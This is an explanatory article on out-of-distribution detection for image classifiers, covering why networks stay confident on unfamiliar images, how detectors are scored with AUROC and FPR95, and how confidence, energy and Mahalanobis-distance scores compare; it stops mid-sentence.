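# Out-of-distribution detection in image classifiers: how to test whether a network should be trusted on unfamiliar images

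## What a classifier does with an image unlike its training data

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. It does this even when none of the labels fit, so a network with only the labels "cat" and "dog" will label a photograph of an aeroplane as one or the other. This is why classifiers need out-of-distribution detection, the task of noticing, while the classifier is in use, that a picture does not belong to the kind of data it was trained on. For this network, photographs of cats and dogs are in-distribution (ID) images, and the photograph of the aeroplane is an out-of-distribution (OOD) image.

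Statisticians have studied anomalies and outliers for decades, but work on the problem for deep networks is recent. Much of it goes back to Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), which proposed standard tasks and measures. They worried that classifiers would fail silently, with users accepting wrong predictions because nothing warned them. For example, a diagnostic model might keep classifying with high confidence when it should flag a difficult case for a doctor.

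### From pixels to a label

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trained classifier as two parts in sequence. The first, the feature extractor, is nearly the whole network. It passes the pixel values through many layers, each of which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds constants (the biases) and usually applies a simple nonlinear function. Its output is the feature vector $h$, a list of perhaps several hundred or a few thousand numbers. Training shapes these numbers to separate the known classes and does not favour features that would only help to recognise something else.

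After the extractor comes a single linear layer, which computes a raw score, or logit, for each known class $k$:

$$z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k.$$

The softmax function then converts the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The network's answer is the class with the largest $p_k$, and that largest value usually goes by the name of confidence.

Since the softmax values sum to one over the known classes, the classifier cannot assign any probability to "none of these". The values also depend only on the differences between logits. Logits of 9 for cat and 7 for dog give cat a confidence of 0.88, and so do logits of −7 and −9, although the second pair might come from an image with almost no evidence for either animal. The exponential also turns modest differences into near certainty. With two classes, a gap of 1 between the logits gives a confidence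 of 0.73, a gap of 3 gives 0.95, and a gap of 5 gives 0.993. Hendrycks and Gimpel blamed this fast growth for much of the misplaced confidence they observed. When they fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%.

### What test accuracy measures

Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on images that played no part in training but come from the same source. Write $P$ for the distribution that produces those images with their true labels $y$, and $f(x)$ for the label the network gives to image $x$. Then

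$$\text{accuracy}(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\,f(x)=y\,].$$

Accuracy is an average in which each image counts in proportion to how often $P$ produces it, so images that $P$ never produces don't affect the average. If the cat-or-dog network's answer changed for every aeroplane, X-ray and road sign, its accuracy would stay the same.

Two networks can give the same labels to every image like their training data and different labels to an unfamiliar one. In an invented example, every cat in the training photographs has pointed ears and a short muzzle, and every dog has floppy ears and a long muzzle. One network comes to rely on the ears and another on the muzzle. Both give the same label to every photograph of that kind, so no test set of such photographs can distinguish them. An aeroplane has sharp wing tips and a long nose, so the network that relies on ears may label it "cat" and the one that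 relies on muzzles may label it "dog", each with high confidence. Li and colleagues note that even a single network can confidently label an aeroplane as a cat or a dog when the two look nothing alike overall, as long as the aeroplane contains features that the network uses to tell cats from dogs.

In *Agree to Disagree*, Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) deliberately trained two networks that fit the same images but handled unfamiliar ones differently. They gave each handwritten digit its own colour (every 1 was pink and every 5 orange, for example), so a rule based on colour and a rule based on shape would give the same answers on these images. A network trained in the normal way learned to use colour, the simpler feature, and scored 12.3% on randomly coloured digits, hardly better than guessing among ten classes. They then trained a second network to fit the same training digits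 but give different answers from the first on unlabelled, randomly coloured digits. It scored 90.2% on digits with random colours.

That experiment is contrived, since the colours matched the labels perfectly and the second network had access to unlabelled images from the changed setting. On a similar but more natural task, telling waterbirds from landbirds across different backgrounds, the method raised accuracy only from 86.0% to 88.7%. But networks can also differ on unfamiliar images when nobody has trained them to. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, on ImageNet-1k, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The copies differed only in the random seed, which set their starting weights and other chance elements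 of training. Their accuracy on the normal test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the normal images did little to predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

The copies also disagreed with each other more often. Two copies gave different answers on 24.5% of normal images from 113 of the classes, and on 50.9% of images from ObjectNet, which shows objects from those classes in unusual settings and positions. Every image had a correct label among the 1,000, so the experiment does not measure disagreement on unknown classes. The copies would probably not agree more closely there, because training constrains their answers even less.

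### Why confidence can be high far from the data

A network can be confident about an image even when its training gave it no guidance. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that high confidence is unavoidable for a large family of networks if the input can go far enough from the training data. These networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\max(0,t)$, as their nonlinear function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The family includes convolutional and residual networks with the usual kinds of pooling.

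Their proof follows an input $x$ along a ray: multiply every pixel value by a number $a$ and let $a$ grow.

1. For any given input, each ReLU is either on (its input is positive) or off. As long as the pattern of on and off stays fixed, every layer is a linear operation plus a constant, and so is the whole network: the logits are $Vx + c$ for some matrix $V$ and vector $c$.
2. A network has finitely many units, hence finitely many patterns. Each pattern holds over a convex region of the input space with flat sides.
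3. A straight line that leaves a convex region cannot enter it again. The ray therefore crosses a finite number of regions and then stays in the last one for good.
4. In that last region the logit of class $k$ is $a\,(v_k\cdot x) + c_k$, where $v_k$ is the $k$-th row of $V$. The gap between the leading class $k$ and a rival $l$ is $a\,(v_k - v_l)\cdot x + (c_k - c_l)$. The first term grows in proportion to $a$ and the second stays put, so the gap grows without limit and the softmax value of the leading class tends to 1.

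The theorem requires all rows of $V$ to be different, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition. It allows for exceptions in directions where two classes tie exactly.

For example, if there are two classes and the gap in the last region is $0.8a + 0.1$, the confidence is $1/(1+e^{-(0.8a+0.1)})$. At $a = 1$ the gap is 0.9 and the confidence is 0.71. At $a = 10$ the gap is 8.1 and the confidence is 0.9997. Dividing all logits by a constant before the softmax, a common way to reduce overconfidence, only means that the confidence gets this high at a larger $a$. With a divisor of 10, it reaches 0.9997 at an $a$ of about 101. The problem comes from the architecture. The same paper shows that a radial basis function network ends up with equal confidence in every class far from the training data, because its logits depend on the distance to stored training points and approach zero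 far from all of them.

This theorem does not by itself explain silent failures on photographs, because pixel values are limited to a fixed range (0 to 1, after the usual rescaling). The theorem guarantees high confidence only for some large enough $a$, and scaling an image by that much may produce brightness values that no image file can hold. Hein and colleagues point this out, and they measured how much scaling was needed to bring a network to 99.9% confidence on random noise. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes (the related CIFAR-100 has the same number of photographs in 100 classes).

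When they then forced the scaled noise back into the legal pixel range, the CIFAR-10 network's confidence still exceeded 95% on 99.9% of the images. Overconfidence therefore does occur on legal inputs, but the theorem no longer explains it, because forcing pixels back into range moves the images off the straight ray. The images were also harsh, saturated noise, which a camera is unlikely to produce. The network was less confident on real photographs of unfamiliar things. Its confidence averaged 80.0% on photographs of house numbers and 76.4% on CIFAR-100, whose classes it had never trained on, compared with 94.9% on its own test images. Both averages are still far above 10%, the confidence it would have if it gave all ten classes equal probability.

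There is also evidence of the opposite tendency on real data. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, trained networks on eight datasets, most of them images, and tested them on data that differed from the training set by varying amounts. They measured this difference by training a small separate model to tell the two sets apart, and the better it did, the less familiar the data. As the data became less familiar, the networks' outputs moved towards a constant, which was the best single answer one could give without looking at the input. For a classifier with ten equally common classes, that constant is 10% for each class.

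Kang and colleagues attribute this tendency to unfamiliar inputs producing smaller features. Each layer's weights respond strongly to the directions in which training data vary, and unfamiliar inputs lie less in those directions. The signal therefore shrinks from layer to layer until the biases dominate the output, and the biases alone produce something close to the constant prediction. Kang and colleagues found exceptions, including adversarial images (images altered by small, deliberately chosen changes), and say they cannot yet characterise when the tendency holds.

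The two results are compatible because Hein and colleagues make an input enormous, while Kang and colleagues study inputs of ordinary size whose features come out small. But the tendency towards caution is an average over whole datasets, so someone relying on the answer for one image cannot count on it. When a network is confident about an unfamiliar photograph, the most likely reason is that, as in the aeroplane example, the photograph contains something the network uses to tell its known classes apart.

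### Fooling images

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) is the best-known demonstration that a classifier can assign high confidence to a class the image does not show. It tested AlexNet, a leading ImageNet classifier of its day, whose top prediction was wrong for 42.6% of test images. An evolutionary algorithm searched for images that AlexNet would label with high confidence, storing the highest-scoring image found so far for each of the 1,000 classes. At each step, it picked a stored image at random, made a randomly altered copy, and used the copy to replace the stored image for any class in which the copy scored higher. Because the algorithm selected images only for confidence, it could have produced recognizable pictures of lions and starfish, but it mostly did not.

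In one version, the algorithm started from random noise and altered pixels independently. After 20,000 generations, it had produced images for 45 classes with at least 99% confidence, though to people they looked like television static. This version failed for most classes, and the median confidence across all classes was 21.59%. Another version built images from a compact formula that computes each pixel's colour from its position, which favours symmetry and repetition. After 5,000 generations, its median confidence was 88.11%, about what AlexNet gave to natural images. People would not have named the classes from these patterns either, but the patterns often contained part of the right object. The "baseball", for instance, had red stitching on a white background. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the search needed to produce only the features that distinguish a class and could leave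 out the rest of the object.

All of these images had pixel values within the allowed range, so limits on brightness don't prevent someone from finding such images by searching. The experiment is much weaker evidence about images that turn up by accident. The pixel-by-pixel search started from random noise and needed thousands of generations to produce images that fooled AlexNet, which suggests that the initial noise seldom did.

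Networks newer than AlexNet do better on meaningless images. In *A Comprehensive Assessment Benchmark for Rigorously Evaluating Deep Learning Image Classifiers*, Spratling (2023) tested four newer ImageNet-1k networks with a rule that rejects any image if the network's confidence falls below a cut-off, set so that 95% of correctly classified test images pass. The meaningless images were random noise, random blobs and scrambled photographs. The rule rejected between 95.7% and 99.6% of them for three of the networks, and 58.9% for the fourth, a ResNet-50.

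The same rule did far worse on images from classes outside the training set, where the four networks rejected between 37.8% and 46.7% of the images. Spratling's meaningless images were generated randomly, not by searching for images that fool the network under test, so these figures leave open whether a new search would still find fooling images. Most of these networks now find noise easier to reject than images from unknown classes, so rejecting noise is little evidence that a network will reject photographs of unknown things.

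### Kinds of unfamiliarity

An image can be unfamiliar in two ways that call for different responses. Under semantic shift, the image shows a class that was absent from training, so none of the available labels is correct. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) concludes that the model should then make no prediction. Under covariate shift, the image looks different from the training images because of the weather, the camera or the drawing style, but its class is known, so one of the labels is still correct. ObjectNet and the pixelated photographs above are examples of covariate shift.

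*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats semantic shift and covariate shift as separate axes. A driving system trained only on daytime images faces semantic shift when it encounters its first bicycle, covariate shift when it works at night, and both when it encounters its first bicycle at night. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses "semantic shift" more broadly, to describe a change over time in the distribution of labels rather than only the arrival of a new class.

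Researchers also divide OOD images by difficulty into near-OOD images, which closely resemble the known classes, and far-OOD images, which plainly do not. *OpenOOD* (2022), a widely used collection of test sets and detectors, bases this division on the kind of shift. Its near-OOD sets differ from the training data only in their classes, while its far-OOD sets also differ obviously in appearance. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 is near-OOD, since both consist of small photographs of everyday animals and objects, while images of house numbers are far-OOD. The later release *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) notes that most OOD sets in the literature are far-OOD by this standard, so published results lean towards the easier problem.

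### Scores, thresholds and two measures

To reject unfamiliar images, a system computes a detection score for each image and rejects those that score below a threshold. The score is higher for images that look in-distribution. Spratling's rule uses the confidence as the score and the cut-off as the threshold. Many other scores exist, and researchers mostly compare them by two measures, AUROC and FPR95.

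AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which shows how the rates of correct and incorrect acceptance change as the threshold moves. Hendrycks and Gimpel interpret it more simply as the probability that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image. A value of 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. FPR95 is the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%. With ID images as the positive class, it is the share of OOD images that the system accepts when the threshold lets through 95% of ID images, so lower is better.

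Suppose the cat-or-dog network receives 20 photographs of cats and dogs and five of aeroplanes, and we use its confidence as the detection score. One cat scores 0.58, one dog scores 0.72, and the other 18 animals score between 0.85 and 0.98. The aeroplanes score as follows.

| Aeroplane's score | Cats and dogs that score higher (of 20) | Accepted at a threshold of 0.72? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 0 | yes |
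| 0.80 | 18 | yes |
| 0.65 | 19 | no |
| 0.60 | 19 | no |
| 0.52 | 20 | no |

Pairing each of the 20 animals with each of the five aeroplanes gives 100 pairs. The animal scores higher in 76 of them, so the AUROC is 76%. A threshold of 0.72 accepts 19 of the 20 animals (95%) and two of the five aeroplanes, so the FPR95 is 40%.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a confidence value that is misleading as a probability can still be useful for ranking images. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit network averaged 91% confidence on random noise, but it still reached an AUROC of 90% in separating noise from digits because the digits usually scored even higher.

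FPR95 depends on which class is counted as positive. Some papers count OOD images as positive, which makes FPR95 the share of ID images wrongly rejected at a threshold that catches 95% of the OOD images. In the example, catching at least 95% of the five aeroplanes means catching all five, including the one at 0.99. The threshold must therefore be above 0.99, which rejects every cat and dog. The same 25 scores now give an FPR95 of 100% instead of 40%, while the AUROC is 76% whichever class is positive. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) found both versions in papers that cite one another without explicitly mentioning the switch. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) states that it counts ID as positive. If a paper doesn't state its choice, its FPR95 figures can't safely be compared with those from other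 papers.

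## Deciding which images should be rejected

To compute AUROC or FPR95, a tester must first label each test image as one the system should accept or reject. Researchers use two kinds of label. The outlier label marks an image for rejection if it comes from outside the training domain, even if the network classifies it correctly. The failure label marks any image the network gets wrong, including those from the training domain. Papers on OOD detection mostly use the outlier label, although many say their purpose is to catch wrong predictions.

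### Apes, bears and a meerkat

In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) illustrate the difference with an imaginary classifier that tells apes from bears. They show it eight images, including two apes of breeds missing from the training data, a meerkat and a house number. The table shows how the two labels apply to the kinds of image such a classifier can be given.

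| Image | Network's answer | Outlier label | Failure label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ape or bear like those in training | right | accept | accept |
| Ape or bear like those in training | wrong | accept | reject |
| Ape of an unseen breed, or a blurred bear | right | disputed | accept |
| Ape of an unseen breed, or a blurred bear | wrong | disputed | reject |
| Meerkat | wrong | reject | reject |
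| House number | wrong | reject | reject |

The labels agree on the meerkat and the house number, since neither "ape" nor "bear" can be right. They disagree on a familiar-looking ape that the network classifies as a bear. A detection score that ranks this image low would prevent a mistake, but is penalized for it under the outlier label.

There is no settled rule for whether unseen breeds and blurred photographs count as out-of-distribution (OOD). Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) show the problem in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* by brightening CIFAR-10 photographs in steps. At one level, a network's accuracy had dropped by about 13% but was still above 80%. It is hard to say whether such photographs are OOD, and rejecting them all would discard mostly correct answers.

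Some researchers settle the question by definition. *COOkeD* (2025) restricts OOD detection to semantic shift and treats covariate-shifted images as in-distribution (ID), because the classifier should be able to handle them. "Full-spectrum" benchmarks, which *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses, apply the same rule by adding covariate-shifted images to the ID test set. This removes the ambiguity, but it also rewards a detector for accepting a blurred bear that the network misclassifies as an ape.

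### Three pitfalls

Jaeger and colleagues found three pitfalls in the literature. One is using the outlier label to judge how well a score catches mistakes. Another is that four research communities (on OOD detection, misclassification detection, selective classification and uncertainty) all work on catching wrong predictions but use different measures and rarely compare methods. This matters because some methods change how the network trains, and therefore which answers it gets wrong. A method that makes the network less accurate can add mistakes that are easy to spot, which may raise its AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones.

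Jaeger and colleagues give the example of ConfidNet, which trains an extra module to estimate whether an answer is right. Its original paper reported that it ranked answers better than a method that averages the softmax over many runs, with random parts of the network switched off each time. But the averaging method made the network more accurate. In the new comparison, it got 75.5% of CIFAR-100 test images right, against 73.3% with ConfidNet. Jaeger and colleagues therefore measured the error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over all thresholds, which reflects both the network's accuracy and the ranking. The averaging method had the lower error rate, at 6.7% against 7.3% for ConfidNet.

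The remaining pitfall is a narrow choice of test images. OOD papers tested almost only on new classes, and the other communities tested almost only on images from the same source as the training data. Few tested on known classes under changed conditions, such as new breeds or scans from a different hospital, although researchers who study accuracy under such shifts had already built suitable test sets. Jaeger and colleagues object to the term "near-OOD" for new classes that resemble the known ones, because a known class in unfamiliar conditions is even nearer.

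### What happened when the failure label replaced the outlier label

The FD-Shifts study compared confidence scores from all four research communities on six image collections, including wildlife photographs and microscope images of tissue. The tests covered ordinary test images, corrupted images, unseen sub-classes and new classes. No published method in the study beat plain softmax confidence across this range. The methods designed for OOD detection did best only on new classes.

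The table gives some of the results for a vision transformer (ViT), a newer type of network than convolutional ones, fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. It compares confidence with the Mahalanobis distance, a score based on how far an image's features lie from those of the known classes. The figures are average error rates among accepted predictions.

| Test images | Confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
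| Ordinary test images | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Unseen sub-classes (network trained on broader classes) | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| Corrupted images | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| New classes from TinyImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| House numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |

The rates for new classes are high partly because the average includes thresholds so low that the system accepts nearly everything. For these tests, Jaeger and colleagues left out the familiar images that the network misclassified, so rejecting them did not affect a score's results. They concluded that OOD methods are useful mainly when the new images come from a very different context. The distance score does a little better in this table, where it also leads on CIFAR-10, a near-OOD set.

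Rounding can also easily make confidence look worse at separating right answers from wrong ones than it is. In the usual 32-bit number format, many of a ViT's confidence values round to exactly 1, so they can't be ranked against each other. On CIFAR-10, switching to 64 bits raised the AUROC for this task from 85.9% to 94.9%.

Guérin and colleagues propose replacing OOD detection with "out-of-model-scope" detection. They define a network's scope as the set of inputs it classifies correctly, and a perfect monitor as one that rejects everything else. Scope varies between networks, so each network needs its own monitor. To see how far OOD detection falls short of this, they simulated a perfect OOD detector, which rejects every OOD image and accepts every ID image. They tested it with two networks on 27 OOD sets, nine each of new classes, covariate shift and adversarial images.

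With new classes, the perfect OOD detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases. It missed a larger share under covariate shift and adversarial attack, where it also rejected many correct answers. All the errors it missed were on ID images, so the percentage depends heavily on the mix of images. Suppose a network gets 100 of 1,000 ID images wrong and also receives 1,000 images of new classes. It makes 1,100 errors, and a perfect OOD detector misses 100 of them, or 9%. If only ten images show new classes, the detector misses 100 of 110 errors, or 91%. When new classes are rare, even a perfect OOD detector would therefore miss most of the network's errors.

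The choice of label can also change which detector looks best. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors and found that their ranking at spotting OOD images poorly predicted their ranking at spotting errors. In *Expecting The Unexpected*, Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2024) found instead that methods ranked much the same on corrupted and adversarial images, whether the task was to flag every altered image or only the misclassified ones. However, their error test compared misclassified altered images with correctly classified originals. It left out altered images that the network got right and originals that it got wrong, which are the cases where the two labels can disagree.

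Counting misclassified images as ID can change which score performs better. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) compares confidence with GradNorm, a score computed from the network's gradients, on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. With the same network and OOD images, confidence had an FPR95 27.5 points worse than GradNorm's when all ImageNet validation images counted as ID, but 16.6 points better when only the correctly classified ones did. A likely reason is that a ResNet-50 gets roughly a quarter of the validation images wrong, often with low confidence. A threshold that accepts 95% of all validation images has to be low enough to accept many of these mistakes, so it also accepts more OOD images.

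The main part of Zhu and colleagues' study covered 45 classifiers, nine scores and eight test sets. Four of the sets contained new classes, three contained known classes under covariate shift, and one was the ordinary validation set. They counted a decision as an error if the system rejected a correct answer or accepted a wrong one, and they set each threshold to accept 99% of correctly classified training images. With a ResNet-50, the system made errors on 31.6% of images when it used confidence and 69.2% when it used a nearest-neighbour distance, averaged over the eight sets. With another network, SENet154, the nearest-neighbour distance did better, with errors on 24.8% of images against 28.7% for confidence.

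Zhu and colleagues concluded that no score consistently beat confidence by a significant margin, and that progress in OOD detection may have been overestimated. Their results support the first point, but confidence was not always close to the best score. On NASNet-Large, it led to errors on 33.8% of images, compared with 25.0% for the Mahalanobis distance. Confidence also lost its lead on the ResNet-50 when the threshold accepted only 95% of the correctly classified training images.

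Newer detectors have not changed the results much. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) tested 19 existing scores on images of known ImageNet classes: corrupted photographs, drawings and other renditions, and unusually difficult natural photographs. On a ViT, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 85.4%. A nearest-neighbour distance scored 49.4% and the Mahalanobis distance 42.3%, both below the 50% expected by chance. They argue that distances between features mostly measure how well the classes separate, and that confidence already contains this information.

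Their own score, CANARY, uses information that confidence leaves out. It removes from an image's feature vector the 512 directions in which the training features vary most. It then measures how far the remainder is from the corresponding remainders for training images of the predicted class, and combines that distance with confidence. Across five networks, CANARY matched or beat confidence in 382 of 385 tests by their main measure. Its gains were small, though. AUROC rose from 83.2% to 84.1% on the network where confidence did worst, and averaged 85.5% on the ViT. CANARY also can't catch an image whose features are typical of the wrong class.

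### The case for the outlier label

The failure label is the better test if the aim is to catch wrong answers, but there are good reasons to want a detector to do something else.

An image of an unknown class has no right label, as Guérin and colleagues accept, so any class the network assigns is wrong. Labelling the image an outlier and labelling the answer an error would both lead to rejection, but the outlier label also shows why the answer is wrong, which affects what to do next. If the image shows a meerkat, a developer may need to add a class for it, whereas a misclassified ape may only call for more training photographs. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) similarly argues for identifying the kind of shift, because the risks and remedies differ.

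An image that contains two known classes can also be a problem, even though most benchmarks don't count it as OOD. Guille-Escuret and colleagues imagine a system that screens for dangerous objects and receives a picture of a knife and a hat. If it labels the picture "hat", the label is correct for one of the objects, but the system may pass the picture as safe.

A correct answer on a shifted image may also be luck. If a cat-or-dog network guesses at photographs too blurred to recognise, it will be right about half the time. The failure label would then mark about half of the photographs for acceptance, but no detection score could separate them from the rest, because nothing in the images distinguishes the lucky guesses. D'Amour and colleagues found that copies of one network disagreed with each other, which makes this a practical concern, since one copy may correctly label an image that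 another gets wrong. The argument is weak where accuracy remains well above chance, as with the brightened photographs, and strongest where nobody has measured accuracy.

Perhaps the most important reason to reject unfamiliar images, even those the network classifies correctly, is that test results cover only the domain the test images came from. This applies to thresholds as well as accuracy. Jaeger and colleagues chose thresholds on CIFAR-100 validation images to keep the error rate among accepted predictions below 15%. The error rate stayed below that limit on test images from the same source but began to exceed it on corrupted ones. A failure detector set up on familiar images can therefore become unreliable when the images change, and an outlier flag at least warns the user that this may have happened.

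How much change should trigger the flag is a matter of judgement. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that a network should not try to handle every covariate shift, since shifts range from harmless corruptions to artefacts that make the task invalid. It accepts that no universal boundary separates the two. Li and colleagues note that in many uses, a network that copes with mild covariate shift may be preferable to a detector that flags it. These positions are compatible because they concern different degrees of shift.

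An image may be worth flagging even if the network classifies it correctly. Guille-Escuret and colleagues point out that a system may need to identify synthetic images, and that a security team may want to know about an adversarial attack that failed.

### Matching the target to the use

The failure label suits a system whose users mainly want correct answers from a fixed list. For example, a wildlife survey might sort camera photographs by species and send the rejected ones to a biologist. The survey should keep a photograph of a deer in unusually heavy snow if the classifier labels it correctly, and reject one labelled as an elk even if the light is perfect. The tester should therefore use labelled photographs from many conditions and count the classifier's right and wrong answers.

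If the survey is instead meant to find species missing from its list, the target is semantic shift. The detector should flag an animal of an unlisted species but not a deer in snow. Confusing deer with elk is a separate problem, so the tester can leave those mistakes out of the evaluation, as Jaeger and colleagues do.

The broadest target, any image from outside the tested domain, suits a diagnostic network that a hospital has tested on scans from only one machine. Scans from a new machine should go to a doctor until the hospital has measured the network's accuracy on them. The network will be right about some of the rejected scans, but the hospital doesn't yet know how many.

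A system can also be designed to reject both OOD images and likely mistakes. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) use a separate score and threshold for each, and accept an answer only if it passes both. They measured the result with F1, which combines the share of accepted answers that are correct with the share of ID images that the system accepts and classifies correctly. On a CIFAR-100 network, confidence alone gave an F1 of 67.4% when the test included near-OOD images and 57.0% when it included far-OOD images. Adding the best second score raised these figures to 67.7% and 59.2%.

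Even these gains are somewhat inflated, because Li, Sha and colleagues chose the best pair of thresholds on the test images. Under that procedure, using two scores can never give a worse result than using one, since one threshold can be set low enough to reject nothing. In a fairer trial, they chose the thresholds with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set and then tested on handwritten digits. Using two scores gave an F1 of 26.0%, compared with 24.9% for the better single score.

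## Choosing a score that flags unfamiliar images

After deciding which images the system should reject, a tester chooses a detection score. Most scores in use come from post-hoc detectors, which compute a number from a trained network without retraining it. These detectors measure unfamiliarity indirectly, using quantities that tend to be higher for images like the training data, such as the largest logit. They fail on images for which that tendency doesn't hold.

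### Scores from the network's outputs

The simplest score is the network's confidence, which papers call the maximum softmax probability:

$$S_{\text{conf}}(x) = \max_k p_k.$$

One score is the maximum softmax probability, the highest probability the network assigns to any class. It requires only the network's ordinary output. Hendrycks and Gimpel used it to detect photographs of scenes as unfamiliar, and reached an AUROC of 95% with a CIFAR-10 network and 91% with a CIFAR-100 network.

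Confidence depends only on the differences between logits, so it carries no information about their overall level. Two other scores do. One is the maximum logit, $\max_k z_k$. The other is the energy, a quantity borrowed from physics, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define (in its usual form) as

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

Familiar images should have low energy, so the detection score is $-E(x)$. This score is usually close to the maximum logit because the largest logit dominates the sum. With $K$ classes, $-E(x)$ exceeds the maximum logit by at most $\log K$, or 6.9 for 1,000 classes.

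Suppose a network with three classes produces these logits for two images:

| Logits | Confidence | Maximum logit | Energy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (10, 2, 1) | 0.9995 | 10 | about −10 |
| (5, −3, −4) | 0.9995 | 5 | about −5 |

The second set of logits is the first with 5 subtracted from each, so a threshold on the maximum logit or the energy can separate the two images, unlike a threshold on confidence.

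The second image in the example could be a faint photograph of a known class, so the example doesn't show that it is OOD. Training also doesn't guarantee that familiar images get higher logits. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is $-\log p_y$ for the correct class $y$, and adding 5 to every logit leaves it unchanged. We therefore have to check for each network whether the level of the logits helps detect OOD images.

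Energy helped with one real pair of images from Liu and colleagues. A CIFAR-10 network gave a confidence of 1.0 to a familiar image and 0.99 to a house number, while the negative energy, $-E$, was 11.19 and 7.11. Over six OOD sets, replacing confidence with energy lowered the average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0%. The average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and AUROC fell on house numbers and textures. Most of the gain was therefore near the 95% threshold rather than across the whole ranking.

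*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) recommends the maximum logit as a baseline for networks with many classes, where it clearly outperformed confidence. One likely reason is that many classes look alike. If a photograph of a dog gets a logit of 10 for each of two similar breeds, the network's confidence is at most 0.5, even though both logits are strong evidence of a dog.

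The advantage is smaller across a wide range of networks. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) tested 44 public ImageNet classifiers on five OOD sets. The average FPR95 was 52.7% for confidence, 49.0% for the maximum logit and 53.0% for energy. On the convolutional network ConvNeXt-B, energy accepted 90.9% of OOD images and confidence accepted 61.4%.

### Distance from the known classes

Another family of scores measures how far an image's feature vector $h$ lies from those of the training images. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) uses the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much the features normally vary in each direction.

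1. For each class $c$, average the feature vectors of its training images to get the class mean $\mu_c$.
2. Subtract from every training vector the mean of its class, and compute a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$ from all the differences. It records how much the features vary around their class means and which of them vary together.
3. For a new image, find the smallest distance to any class mean and reverse its sign:

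$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = -\min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c).$$

Suppose a cat-or-dog network has only two features. The mean is (0, 0) for cats and (0, 8) for dogs. Around both means, the first feature has a standard deviation of 2 and the second has a standard deviation of 0.5, and they vary independently. Image A has features (3, 0) and image B has features (0, 2). B is closer to the cat mean in a straight line, at a distance of 2 compared with 3 for A. But A is 1.5 standard deviations from the cat mean, while B is 4 standard deviations away. The formula squares and negates these numbers, so A scores −2.25 and B scores −16, and a threshold of −10 would reject only B.

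Confidence would probably not flag B. Its squared distance from the dogs is 144, so B matches the cats far better than the dogs. If each class had the bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution the method assumes, and cats and dogs were equally common, the probability of "cat" would be $1/(1+e^{-64})$, almost exactly 1. Lee and colleagues point out that a softmax classifier has the same mathematical form as this calculation.

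In one test of a CIFAR-10 network on house numbers, the FPR95 was 67.5% for confidence and 45.5% for the basic distance. Two additions reduced the distance's FPR95 to 3.6%. One slightly alters each image's pixels in the direction that raises its score, and the other combines distances from several layers, with weights fitted on validation images. These additions have settings that need tuning. Most later work uses only the final feature vector, for which the basic distance has no settings.

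The basic distance works very well on some networks and badly on others. *In or Out?* (2023) introduced NINCO, a set of images from classes outside ImageNet-1k. When Müller and Hein tested the distance on NINCO, the FPR95 was 31.3% on one ViT and 58.2% on SwinV2-B, although SwinV2-B is the more accurate network. They traced the difference to the lengths of the feature vectors. If the features in a class followed a high-dimensional Gaussian distribution, their vectors would have nearly the same length. On SwinV2-B the lengths varied widely, and images with short vectors got small distances whether they were familiar or not. Single-colour images can produce short vectors, so the detector may accept them.

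Mahalanobis++ removes this effect by dividing every feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the distance:

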